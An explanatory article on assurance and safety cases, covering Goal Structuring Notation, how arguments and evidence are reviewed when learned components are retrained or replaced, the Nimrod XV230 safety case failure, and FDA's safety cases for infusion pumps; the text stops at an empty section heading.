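# Assurance cases for AI systems that are retrained or replaced

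## What an assurance case contains and how it is reviewed

An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. An assurance case for safety is usually called a safety case. Manufacturers and operators write them to persuade somebody else, usually a regulator, customer or independent assessor, that a system such as a reactor, a signalling system or a drug pump is fit for a particular use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to a series of industrial disasters (the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988). It lists rail, road vehicles, nuclear power, aviation, medicine, oil and gas, and defence among the industries that now use safety cases.

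A safety case makes an argument about a system, and that argument can become outdated when the system changes. Machine learning makes it harder to keep the case current because a developer can retrain a component every few weeks, or replace it with another company's by editing one line of a settings file, and neither change updates the case. The same form of argument might also work for something much smaller than a whole system, such as a single decision to let an AI agent (a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools) send an email. Both uses depend heavily on how people build and check the arguments.

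A claim is a statement, either true or false, that the case has to support. Evidence is whatever the author offers to support a claim, such as a test result, an analysis or a log.

### Why test results need an argument

Test results don't include the reasons for thinking they are the right evidence. Suppose a detector finds 99% of the people in 20,000 photographs. How good that result is depends on whether the photographs resemble the place where the detector will work, what happens when it misses someone, and what else in the system would catch the miss, none of which is in the test report.

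For a long time engineers could do without an explicit explanation of why their evidence was enough. Rushby (2015) recounts in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that early assurance was based on past accidents. Investigators studied them, industries adopted practices to prevent a repeat, and a manufacturer earned approval by showing that it had followed those practices. This works as long as the next system resembles the last one. Modern guidelines are less prescriptive but still partly follow this approach. Rushby's example is DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software. An applicant may use other methods if it can give a rationale for them, but Rushby points out that DO-178C contains no explicit rationale for its own methods, so the applicant has nothing to compare its rationale with. An assurance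 case supplies the missing rationale by requiring its author to write down why the evidence, taken together, is enough.

The arguments in an assurance case are nearly always inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable but don't guarantee it, because nobody can test every circumstance a system will meet. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, a guidance page for defence projects, ranks the kinds of support an argument can use. Formal proof and repeatable measurement come first, then statistical estimates with a confidence level, then independent review, and finally indirect support such as the competence of the staff or the process they followed. Formal proof is rarely available for a learned component, so the argument relies mostly on statistics, which always describe a particular version of the component.

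### Goal Structuring Notation

The most common way to set out such an argument is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram language developed at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation. Volunteers in the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, now maintain the standard.

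This section introduces all the elements of an assurance case through an invented example, a self-driving cart that carries linen along hospital corridors. A learned detector identifies people in images from the cart's camera, and a separate controller applies the brake when the detector reports someone ahead.

The top claim is "The cart is acceptably safe to operate in the corridors of Block B." In GSN, a claim is called a *goal* and drawn as a rectangle; this one is labelled G1. Below G1 is a *strategy*, a parallelogram that briefly describes the reasoning, in this case "Argument over seeing people and stopping for them." The strategy leads to two sub-claims that together are meant to establish G1. G2 is "The detector reports every person who is within six metres ahead of the cart," and G3 is "The brake stops the cart within three metres of a report."

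Three further elements appear at the side of the diagram. A *context* element defines the terms, here by referring to the floor plan of Block B and the list of component versions. An *assumption*, an oval marked A, is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support, such as "Nobody steps out of a doorway less than three metres ahead." A reviewer should challenge that statement. A *justification*, an oval marked J, gives the reason for a choice, such as "Collision is the only hazard that the hospital's risk assessment rates as serious." If nobody had tested the brake yet, G3 would carry a small hollow diamond, which marks an *undeveloped* element, a line of argument the author has not finished.

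The *solutions* are at the bottom, drawn as circles. A solution only refers to a piece of evidence, which is in a separate document such as a test report or a log file. The cart's assurance case has three solutions.

| Solution | Claim it supports | Versions it concerns | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sn1: results on 20,000 recorded corridor images | G2 | Detector 2.3 | The developer's test team |
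| Sn2: log of a two-week corridor trial | G2 | Detector 2.3, camera firmware 1.8 | The hospital's engineers |
| Sn3: braking test report | G3 | Brake controller 4.1 | An outside laboratory |

The rows of this table and the links above them make up an evidence chain, which is the recorded path from a claim to its evidence, to the exact version of the system that the evidence describes, and to whoever produced the evidence. GSN requires a solution to have only an identifier and a noun phrase, so "Sn1: detector test results" follows every rule of the notation but omits the version and the tester. The identifier was optional until Version 3 of the standard, according to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's slides, *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021).

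Two kinds of link join the elements. *SupportedBy*, a line with a solid arrowhead, runs from a goal to the strategy, sub-goals or solutions that support it. *InContextOf*, a line with a hollow arrowhead, runs from a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions and justifications. The links may not form a loop, since a claim would then support itself. A context or assumption applies to everything below the point where the author attaches it, while a justification applies only to its own element. For example, if a context element attached to G1 contains "detector 2.3", it fixes the meaning of every claim below. Changing that text to "2.4" makes G2 a claim about a different detector, even though the wording of G2 stays the same.

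The main alternative to GSN is Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), which the firm Adelard developed. CAE diagrams contain the same elements but use different shapes and point the arrows the other way. CAE users tend to write out the justification for each step at length, while GSN users rely on the diagram to show the structure. Rushby finds that neither notation defines some of its elements precisely, context and assumptions in particular, so two careful people can interpret the same diagram differently.

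A diagram can also make an argument look more rigorous than it is. The UK Ministry of Defence cautions that this can happen when GSN is badly applied, and that a reader will find it harder to notice what is missing than to check what is there. The cart's diagram, for example, has no claim about people who walk into the cart from behind, and nothing in its layout would alert a reader to the omission.

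### The parts of Version 3 that bear on change and audit

Version 3 of the GSN standard, published in May 2021, extended the notation. Its support for patterns, modules, confidence arguments, and challenges matters when a component changes or an outsider has to check the case.

A pattern is an argument with blanks in it. It has a placeholder where a finished argument would name "detector 2.3", and special marks show where a branch may repeat or where the author must choose among alternatives. A developer who expects to release a new detector every month can reuse the pattern instead of rebuilding the argument each time. A special form of pattern, which the standard calls a template, saves more work by using one diagram and a table of values to fill it. The danger is that someone will fill in the new version number without checking whether the reasoning still fits. The SCSC Assurance Case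 Working Group recommends that every pattern come with a written description, including when it applies and what work remains after someone has used it. How much this helps depends on whether people keep reading the description for later releases.

Modules divide a large case into pieces that different teams can own. Each module has a published interface that lists the claims it can support for other modules, the claims for which it needs support from them, and the context for both. A contract records how a claim in one module supports a claim in another. The cart's argument might keep the detector in its own module, so that the main case relies on the claim "reports every person within six metres" without referring directly to the tests that establish it. Replacing the detector would then, in principle, require new work only on that module and its contract.

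The contract has to be checked again, and the check is more about context than wording. The group gives the example of a top claim that must hold seven days a week and a supporting claim whose context covers only Monday to Friday. Both arguments may be sound, but the contract is still invalid. A subtler mismatch would arise if the test computer had a faster processor than the product. Rushby complained in 2015 that modular GSN did too little to ensure that the people who define a claim and the people who use it mean the same thing. The interfaces and contracts of 2021 look like progress on this point, though a person still has to make the comparison.

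Modules also affect what an auditor can see. A supplier can publish a module's interface and keep the argument behind it private. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group says one purpose of this feature is to protect intellectual property in third-party products. The hospital then receives a claim about the detector without seeing the evidence, and must decide how far to trust it.

If each module cites a specific version of the others, revising one means revising every module that cites it, and then every module that cites those, which defeats the purpose of having modules. The group suggests using a single index document that lists which version of each module belongs to the current baseline and links to the matching baseline of the product. For a system that changes often, this index may be the most useful page in the case, because it is the only place that lists the versions of the argument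 and the system together.

Confidence arguments address doubts about the case itself. The author marks a link or reference with a small solid square, called an assurance claim point, and writes a separate argument for trusting it. In the standard's example, the case for a hypothetical insulin pump relies on a design document. The argument for trusting that document includes a claim that any remaining doubt about whether the correct version was used is acceptable. Authors can therefore use GSN to claim explicitly that evidence is current, but they don't have to.

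Finally, the standard includes a notation for objections, which it calls the dialectic extension. A dashed arrow marks a challenge to any element or link, and a cross marks something that a challenge has defeated. A challenge can itself be challenged, and if the counter-challenge succeeds, the original claim stands again. The group's slides link this feature to Charles Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias in safety cases, which he made after the loss of a British military aircraft.

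The standard's advice on where to direct a challenge fits retraining almost exactly. The group observes that it is easy to challenge valid evidence when the real fault lies in how the author uses it. Suppose the developer releases detector 2.4. The test report Sn1 is still true, because detector 2.3 did find those people in those photographs, so the challenge belongs on the link between G2 and its evidence. Deciding how much of the argument higher in the diagram is also affected takes expert judgement, and the group advises authors to record their reasons in the accompanying text.

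### Reviewing the argument

In a 2007 workshop paper, Tim Kelly, whose doctoral work at York did much to shape GSN, set out a four-step method for reviewing these arguments. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group reproduces the method in the standard. The steps run from easiest to hardest, and each depends on the one before it, so a reviewer who cannot complete a step should generally stop and send the case back.

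The reviewer first works out the argument by identifying its claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence. Professional safety case reviewers report that this is a large part of their difficulty, and they speak of "industrial archaeology" to uncover what the author meant. A good GSN diagram makes this step quick and exposes cheats, such as a strategy box that contains an unsupported claim.

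Next the reviewer checks the argument's form, looking for circular reasoning, claims without support, evidence that supports no claim, and fragments unconnected to the rest. Software can do part of this check because it requires no knowledge of the system.

The third check is whether the argument is specific enough to judge. The cart's argument, for example, needs to define "person", because toddlers and patients who have fallen to the floor are people too, and the detector may do badly on both. There is little point in reviewing the argument further until the author defines the word, because an argument can look weak just because it is unclear.

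Then the reviewer tries to defeat it. The standard offers six things to look at:

- *Coverage*: whether the evidence reaches as far as the claim. Photographs taken by day do not cover the night shift.
- *Dependency*: whether separate items of evidence are really separate. If the image tests and the corridor trial both relied on the same faulty labelling tool, the two results count for less than two.
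- *Definition*: whether the author has narrowed the claim until it is useless. The group's example is a system that is safe on Tuesdays.
- *Directness*: whether the evidence concerns the product or only the process that made it.
- *Relevance*: whether the evidence bears on this claim at all.
- *Robustness*: how much could change before the claim fails. A brake that stops the cart in 2.9 metres meets a limit of three, just.

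The group describes a relevance problem that it considers subtle. Someone claims that a later version of some software meets a requirement, but the tests were done on an earlier version.

An attack can be a rebuttal or an undercutting objection. A rebuttal gives grounds for the opposite conclusion, such as an incident report of a failure that the case claims has never happened. An undercutting objection breaks the step that leads to the conclusion without disputing the conclusion itself. For example, someone might argue that a driver is breaking the speed limit because the car is doing 80 miles an hour. Pointing out that the car is on a private road undercuts that argument, though the driver may still be dangerous. (The group acknowledges that it uses these terms slightly differently elsewhere in the standard and says it will fix this in the next version.) Objecting that a test report is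 old is also undercutting, because it removes a reason to think detector 2.4 is safe without giving a reason to think it is unsafe.

People who write assurance cases tend to look for what supports the conclusion they started with, and both Rushby and Hawkins treat this confirmation bias as a central weakness of the method. Hawkins wants writers to challenge their own argument each time they add a level to it. They can respond to each serious challenge in five ways: rebut it, change the system or the argument, add a confidence argument, add an argument about how people will operate the system, or set up monitoring to detect if the challenge comes true. Independent reviewers, who may know of counter-evidence that the writers haven't seen, examine the argument later. The scheme is sensible, but Hawkins demonstrates it only on a simplified infusion pump and leaves trials on larger systems for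 future work.

### Auditing the evidence

An argument can pass all four of Kelly's steps and still rest on worthless evidence. It may be clear, well formed and hard to defeat, yet cite a test that nobody ran. Sometimes the tests are impeccable but the argument built on them does not follow. The evidence therefore needs its own check, which the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group adds to Kelly's steps as a fifth.

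The auditor checks the claims in the case against the files. For a claim that engineers have closed every hazard in the hazard log, the auditor reads the log to see whether they have. The auditor then judges how far to trust each item. The group lists four factors to consider: how many mistakes turn up in the item, whether competent people reviewed it, how experienced its producer was if it was made by hand, and how good the tool was if one generated it. The auditor should also look for what is missing from the case, which requires expertise in the field.

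Those factors concern how well the evidence was produced. For a system that changes, a reviewer also needs to check whether the evidence is authentic and current. Evidence is authentic if the file is the one the named tester produced and nobody has altered it since. It is current if it concerns the version now in use. The standard mentions a mismatch between versions a step earlier, as one example under relevance, and does not include version matching in its list of integrity factors. A reviewer who reads only "Sn1: detector test results" in the diagram cannot tell whether the versions match. To settle whether evidence is current, an auditor has to compare a record of what the tester tested with a record of what is running today.

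### One configuration tested, another running

A configuration is the set of identified versions (of the model, its prompts, the tools it can call, the controls around it and the hardware) that make up a system at one time. Evidence always comes from a particular configuration, but the claim at the top of the case is about the system as it is now. For example, "The cart is acceptably safe" is about the cart in the corridor this morning. The tests support that claim only if the tested configuration is the same as the current one or differs in ways that do not matter. Authors can easily leave this premise unwritten.

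In his pump example, Hawkins writes the premise down and challenges it. One challenge is that the design document may not match the pump as manufactured, which he answers with a confidence argument about how the company controls its documents. Another is that someone may modify the pump later. The developers answer that nobody credibly can once it has left the factory, and they support this with tamper tests. That is a good answer for a sealed device, but developers who intend to retrain their system cannot give it.

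The premise can fail in three ways, and they call for different work.

Retraining means training a learned component again, usually on new or additional data, to produce a new version. When detector 2.3 becomes 2.4, the developer knows the date, has both versions and can run the old tests on the new one. Renewing Sn1 may therefore take an afternoon, and renewing Sn2 may take another two weeks in the corridor. Sn3 remains valid because it concerns what the brake does after a report, and the brake has not changed. However, a developer cannot tell what retraining changed by inspecting the new version, as a programmer might with a short change to ordinary code. Training on more images of wheelchairs could make the detector worse at seeing people in white coats, and an old test set with few white coats would not reveal this.

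Replacement puts a different component into the same role, as when the hospital removes the camera and its detector and installs a laser scanner from another maker. G2 remains a requirement, but it has lost all its support. The argument above G2 may also need repair, because a new kind of component can fail in new ways. For example, laser scanners can have trouble with glass, and if Block B has glass doors, a hazard list written for cameras might not mention them.

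A supplier may retrain or replace a component without telling the hospital. Suppose the detector runs as an online service, and the supplier improves it one night under the same name and interface. Unlike with a change the hospital makes itself, the people responsible for the safety case do not know about it. The diagram is unchanged and every link in it looks sound. Hawkins treats changes to a system as the natural trigger for reviewing the case, but this works only if somebody notices the change. The hospital can insist on a contract that requires notice or on a fixed version that the supplier may not alter, or it can monitor the cart's behaviour for signs of a change. Hawkins argues for active monitoring because counter-evidence may otherwise invalidate a case without the users' knowledge.

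Once people know of a change, they have to work out which claims and evidence it has put in doubt. This is called change impact analysis, and researchers at York devised a procedure for it. Hawkins leaves this analysis out of his method, but advises that the operator may have to restrict the system or switch it off until the analysis is finished.

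## Military aviation: the Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft that entered service with the Royal Air Force in 1969. On 2 September 2006 one Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet eighteen months earlier. It listed the risk of a fire in the compartment where this one started as "Tolerable".

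In December 2007 the Defence Secretary appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes of the loss. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), is unusually blunt for an official document and criticises individuals by name. Pennington notes in *Normalisation of Deviance* that Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers, worked on ministry premises and borrowed some of the ministry's staff, but thinks the findings leave no doubt about his independence.

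### Who wrote the case and who accepted it

The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review that Pennington quotes. The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, when this one was already under way.

BAE Systems, successor to the companies that had built and modified the Nimrod, carried out the first two phases, identifying and assessing hazards. Its customer was the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the part of the ministry that looked after the aircraft in service. The project team accepted BAE's work and then carried out the third phase, deciding how to treat the remaining risks. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

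According to Haddon-Cave's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE handed over its work with 40% of the hazards "Open" (not fully dealt with) and 30% "Unclassified" (without a risk rating). The two groups overlap. Many of the unfinished entries contained only a vague recommendation for further work. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task, and Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how much was missing.

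### The fire hazard

The fire started in the starboard No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment beside a fuel tank, called "dry" because it is not supposed to contain loose fuel. The bay held fuel pipes, joined by couplings that could leak, and the cross-feed duct, which carried hot compressed air from the engines. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) puts the temperature of the hot-air pipes at about 400 degrees. Insulation covered most of the duct, but the RAF's Board of Inquiry identified an "exposed element", according to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*.

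Haddon-Cave traced the danger to design flaws that the manufacturers had introduced about ten years apart.

| Date (approximate) | Work on the aircraft | Effect on the fire risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Hawker Siddeley fits the cross-feed duct | Puts a very hot pipe in a bay that also contains fuel couplings |
| 1979 | British Aerospace adds the supplementary conditioning pack, an extra air-conditioning unit fed from the duct | Keeps part of the ducting hot for long periods in flight |
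| 1989 | British Aerospace fits permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment | Creates a new way for fuel to overflow and reach the bay |

Most of the wreckage disappeared after the crash, so investigators relied on photographs and recovered recording equipment. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the ducting ignited the fuel. He was less sure where the fuel came from. He thought an overflow during refuelling was the most likely source and a leaking coupling the next most likely. He considered it possible, but much less likely, that a failed duct had damaged a coupling. The coroner disagreed about the fuel's source, and Haddon-Cave rejected the coroner's view. The disagreement matters little when assessing the safety case, because in all three of Haddon-Cave's explanations fuel met hot ducting in the same bay.

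BAE recorded this danger as Hazard H73. Showing that the risk was acceptable required evidence of how often fuel escaped, how often ducts failed, whether fuel could touch hot metal, and whether the crew could put out a fire. BAE did not assess the hazard properly and left it Open and Unclassified. In GSN terms, it was an undeveloped goal. The project team then classified it as Tolerable, which amounted to removing the "undeveloped" marker without adding the missing evidence.

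A fire that destroys the aircraft can be tolerable only if it is very unlikely, and the project team had little basis for thinking it was. Chapter 13 of the review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, criticises the ministry's managers for failing to monitor trends in fuel leaks or analyse past duct failures. Fuel leaks had risen from about 10 a year in 1983 to about 40 in 2006, even though the fleet had shrunk. Nobody could rely on extinguishing the fire either, because the bay had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The project team's leaders had failed to recognise this, though anyone could have found it out by inspecting an aircraft.

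In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". It was direct evidence that the ducting could fail, and it gave the project team one more chance to reconsider the hazards.

At the inquest, Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the project team, said that having fuel couplings in the same compartment as a hot pipe was a "fundamental design flaw". This layout had been visible on every Nimrod for decades. According to Army Technology, Baber testified that the hazard assessment could have identified the fault, but that mistakes in the assessment had concealed it.

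### Why independent review failed

An auditor would have needed very little expertise to discover that the Nimrod safety case was unfinished. Opening the hazard log, as the GSN standard advises, and counting the entries marked Open would have been enough.

According to the executive summary, QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports. It had never clarified its role, and it sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, where he asked no searching questions. The project team had not properly appointed the independent safety adviser it needed to audit the case. Two organisations gave their approval, but neither carried out what an engineer would recognise as an audit, so it is slightly misleading to say that the audit missed H73.

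The project team was poorly placed to make up for this. It had left a relatively junior person to manage the task without enough supervision, had done too little to involve the people who flew and maintained the aircraft in BAE's work, and had not read BAE's reports carefully. Haddon-Cave wrote that it "outsourced its thinking". The finished case appeared to have three organisations behind it, but only BAE knew how much was missing.

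BAE's independence was also limited because it was assessing design decisions that its own predecessors had made. A manufacturer can still assess its own aircraft, which it usually knows better than anyone else, but an outside check becomes more important. Haddon-Cave made independence one of his four principles for reform, along with leadership, people and simplicity, and recommended an airworthiness authority independent of the people running each aircraft.

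The ministry was also cutting costs. The organisation that supported aircraft had a target to cut its output costs by 20% in five years, while operations in Iraq and Afghanistan increased demands on the fleet. Baber told Haddon-Cave that he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a tier of airworthiness supervision above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that such pressures partly explained the failures of the project team's leaders, but he did not excuse them.

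### Thirty years without this accident

The people working on the case widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Haddon-Cave thought this assumption fatally undermined the work and reduced it to a paperwork exercise. People who are already sure an aircraft is safe see an open hazard as a form to complete rather than a possible danger to investigate.

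Service history is real evidence, but it is weak evidence about rare disasters. Suppose accidents of some kind happen at random and at a constant rate. If a fleet flies *n* hours without one, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/*n* per hour. After a hypothetical 300,000 accident-free hours, the rate could still be as high as one in 100,000 per hour. Showing that it was below one in a million would take about three million accident-free hours, far more than a small fleet is likely to fly.

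Even that calculation is too generous, since it treats all the hours as tests of the same aircraft. Hours flown before 1979 provide no evidence about the conditioning pack, and those flown before air-to-air refuelling began provide none about overflows during refuelling. The rising leak count also suggests that the rate was not constant. The people relying on the thirty-year record counted flights by several versions of the Nimrod, in different states of repair, as evidence that the latest version was safe.

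Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* lists "success-engendered optimism" among the causes that Haddon-Cave found for both the loss of XV230 and the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Another is the "normalisation of deviance", where people come to accept a warning sign because nothing terrible has followed it yet. Fuel leaks on an old aircraft are easy to accept this way.

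### Haddon-Cave's criticisms and recommendations

Haddon-Cave also criticized military safety cases in general. He thought they were too long, obscurely written, and prone to giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The ministry routinely outsourced them to consultants who might never have examined the aircraft. Writing a case for an old aircraft became a search through decades-old design documents, and the result described the aircraft as designed, ignoring its deterioration. Auditors checked compliance with the process but neglected the substance of the cases. Completed cases sat on a shelf, where the people flying and maintaining the aircraft couldn't use them.

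He also complained of consultants producing "outsized GSN charts" in back offices, and warned that people who use GSN or Claims-Argument-Evidence can start by assuming that the aircraft is safe and then look for support. He drew on "Are Safety Cases Working?", in which Tim Kelly, who pioneered GSN, warned that an elaborate diagram can make both its author and its readers overconfident.

GSN should be judged by its effect on the reader, but this criticism does not explain the failure with H73, which was in the hazard assessment. No diagram would have supplied the missing evidence about leaks and ducts. A good one might have helped a little by showing the project team, who saw a completed form, that a claim was unsupported.

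Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to write its safety cases in-house and rename them "Risk Cases", so that authors would start by looking for danger. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists his six principles, whose initials spell SHAPED: Succinct, Home-grown, Accessible, Proportionate, Easy to understand and Document-lite. The people who operate an aircraft should be able to find its main risks by reading its safety case.

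Brevity alone would not have saved XV230, since the entry "H73: Tolerable" was already about as short as an entry can be. "Home-grown" is a more promising principle, because the crews and maintainers knew about the leaks. "Document-lite" conflicts with the needs of an auditor, who has to follow the whole evidence chain. The sensible compromise is a short argument that operators can read, with links to detailed evidence that auditors can check.

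Haddon-Cave said in a December 2009 statement that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA), the regulator that the ministry set up after the review, did not adopt the new name and still calls the document an Air System Safety Case. The MAA's *MASSC Issue 3* includes an example of a structured argument built from claims, arguments and evidence, and a chapter on the pitfalls that Nimrod exposed.

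Outside aviation, *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings. ONR expects the users of a safety case to help prepare it, and its owner to have the technical ability to understand contractors' work. It also asks owners to disclose where they used artificial intelligence to draft or analyse a case. That seems a reasonable extension of the concern about contractors, since a project team can leave its thinking to software as easily as to a consultant.

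### Was the method at fault?

One view is that Nimrod is evidence against safety cases themselves. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and spend little time making it safe. According to this source, the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss.

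Defenders reply that the fault lay in how people made this particular case. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* answers a critical paper by Nancy Leveson, an engineering professor at MIT. Wilkinson thinks that she gives too much space to one well-known failure of "what was called a safety case regime", and that published data, such as those from North Sea oil and gas, do not support her criticism.

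Haddon-Cave's findings on hazard H73 mostly support the defenders of safety cases. He concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill, care and attention would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft. He criticised unfinished analysis, misleading assurances and unread reports, which would undermine any method of assessing safety. He also recommended keeping safety cases but reforming and renaming them, which suggests he did not think the method itself had caused the accident.

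But his conclusion that the loss would have been avoided assumes that somebody would have found the danger and that somebody with a budget would have fixed it. His Chapter 13 gives reasons to doubt the second assumption. In 1998 an RAF review team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do too much with too few people and serviceable aircraft. Officials dismissed this as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". They would have found a documented catastrophic fire hazard harder to dismiss and would probably have acted on it, but that is not certain.

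The defenders' reply also doesn't easily explain Haddon-Cave's judgement that the ministry's whole safety case regime was "ineffective and wasteful", which is a broader criticism than that one safety case was done badly. Part of the problem is that the form of the exercise encourages confirmation bias. A completed safety case can also do harm by giving false reassurance. After March 2005, anyone who worried about the No. 7 bay could find an official document calling the risk Tolerable. Over roughly the same period, full airworthiness audits disappeared and the ministry lost people who checked aircraft, though Haddon-Cave doesn't claim that the safety case replaced the audits.

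This reply could also become impossible to refute. If every failed safety case is judged to have been badly made, no accident can count against the method. A fair test would compare accident rates with and without safety cases, controlling for other differences between industries. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) observe in *Safety Cases* that proponents have justified the method by theory and by plausible, common-sense arguments, which are weaker evidence than such a test would provide. Nimrod can't settle whether safety cases work in general, but it does show that requiring one achieves very little if nobody is required to read it.

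### Modifications to an aircraft already accepted as safe

Changes to different systems increased the fire risk. An engineer who examined the conditioning pack only as part of the air-conditioning system, and the refuelling equipment only as part of the fuel system, could miss the danger of having both. Jones and Wilson (2016), in *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)*, call this a zonal hazard, an unsafe interaction between systems caused by their proximity. Engineers can address this by examining the aircraft one compartment at a time and checking how each item could affect those near it.

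This exposes a weakness in dividing an assurance case into modules. If one module covers the fuel system and another covers the hot-air system, and neither relies on a claim from the other, there is no contract between them to check, and a change to one gives nobody a reason to review the other. Someone has to be responsible for the claim that the two systems do not endanger each other, and recheck it whenever either system changes.

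Some of the changes to the Nimrod would not have appeared in a list of modifications. Seals and couplings aged, and the fleet's work changed with the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The ministry had planned to retire this version in 2006, but delays to its replacement kept it flying. Haddon-Cave thought XV230 would probably have been out of service by the time of the accident without those delays. A safety argument that was adequate for an aircraft near retirement needed reviewing once the retirement date moved.

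*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a critic's website, argues that Haddon-Cave started the story too late. It traces the failures to a 1987 policy and contends that the ministry should already have had a safety case and kept it up to date. When the failures began remains in dispute, but if a case had been maintained from the start, engineers could have asked in 1979, and again in 1989, which existing claims the new equipment had put in doubt. Instead, the team that began in 2001 had to reconstruct three decades of decisions at once, when many of the reasons for them had long been forgotten.

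Even careful updating tends to treat the last accepted version as the standard of safety. The 1969 duct was part of the aircraft from the beginning, so an engineer who only compared each new version with the previous one might never have questioned it. So somebody occasionally has to assess the whole system as if nobody had approved it before. The Nimrod safety case was meant to be that assessment, but the people responsible for it started out believing the aircraft was safe.

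## Medical devices: assurance cases for infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers fluid, such as a painkiller, insulin or liquid food, into a patient's body at a controlled rate. A nurse or patient sets the rate and duration. Pumps can deliver smaller amounts more precisely than people can by hand, but a patient on a powerful drug may die if the pump delivers too much or stops without warning.

To sell an ordinary infusion pump in the United States, a company sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a premarket notification, called a 510(k). The company has to show that its pump is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market, the "predicate", and raises no different questions of safety. Because the standard is an accepted device, a flaw that both pumps share can go unquestioned, much like the hot duct in the original Nimrod. By 2010, FDA had good reason to think that the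 accepted pumps were not safe enough.

### Why FDA asked for safety cases

FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events associated with infusion pumps from 2005 through 2009, according to its *White Paper* (2010). Manufacturers issued 87 recalls in the same period. FDA put 70 of them in Class II, where harm is likely to be reversible or serious harm is unlikely, and 14 in Class I, where there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) counts more than 500 deaths among the reported events. Slides from the University of Pennsylvania (2012) give a similar share of deaths, at 1% of reports, and list serious injuries in 34%.

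These figures do not give the risk to a patient. A report records that something went wrong while a pump was in use, but the pump may not have caused it. American hospitals and other care settings also had over two million pumps in 2006. The pattern was more informative than the total, because FDA found the same kinds of problem across manufacturers and types of pump, and concluded that many came from poor design and engineering. Manufacturers had reported some problems as "unknown", and later analysis traced many of those to design.

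One software fault called a "key bounce" made a pump occasionally register a single press of the zero key as two, so a nurse who typed 10 could get 100.

FDA had been responding to such failures one at a time, and admitted that this had not worked. According to Weinstock and Goodenough (2009), in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, FDA's system also concentrated on whether a manufacturer had followed regulations and standards, which is only indirect evidence about the product. They worked at the Software Engineering Institute, which had been discussing assurance cases with FDA since 2005 or 2006.

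In April 2010, FDA issued draft guidance recommending that pump submissions include a safety case. It planned to turn the draft into a regulation binding makers of both new and existing pumps. Manufacturers then tried the idea in what FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) calls "beta testing", and FDA issued the final guidance, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), that December. The guidance is milder than the planned regulation because it is not binding and applies when a company submits a "new, changed, or modified" pump (Federal Register, 2014). It therefore doesn't call for safety cases for old pumps that companies leave unchanged. The Gray Sheet's *Final Guidance* (2014), a trade press article, reported that FDA also seemed to have softened its expectation of clinical studies. In 2023 FDA added a cover note about software documentation, and it still lists the guidance as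 final.

### Start from the hazard

FDA names four hazards that every pump's safety case should address: the wrong amount or timing of delivery, the wrong substance, contamination, and physical injury such as a burn or electric shock. The manufacturer has to find everything that could cause each hazard in its own pump and argue that it has dealt with those causes adequately.

The search has to extend beyond the pump, because FDA counts the tubing, the hospital network, the patient, the user and the surroundings as parts of the system. For example, if someone hangs a pump much higher than the point where the tube enters the patient, gravity can pull the drug through the line even if every component is working as designed.

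A manufacturer could instead list its safety requirements and show that the pump meets each one, but Weinstock and Goodenough explain what this can miss. Suppose the alarm must sound between 10 and 15 minutes before the battery runs out. Engineers test the pump with old and new batteries and under different electrical loads, and the alarm always sounds on time. The pump meets the requirement, but nobody has explained why 10 minutes is long enough for a nurse to come, or shown that a nurse would hear the alarm. If the argument starts with the hazard that a patient's pump stops because nobody has plugged it in, its author has to address those questions.

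### One hazard from claim to evidence

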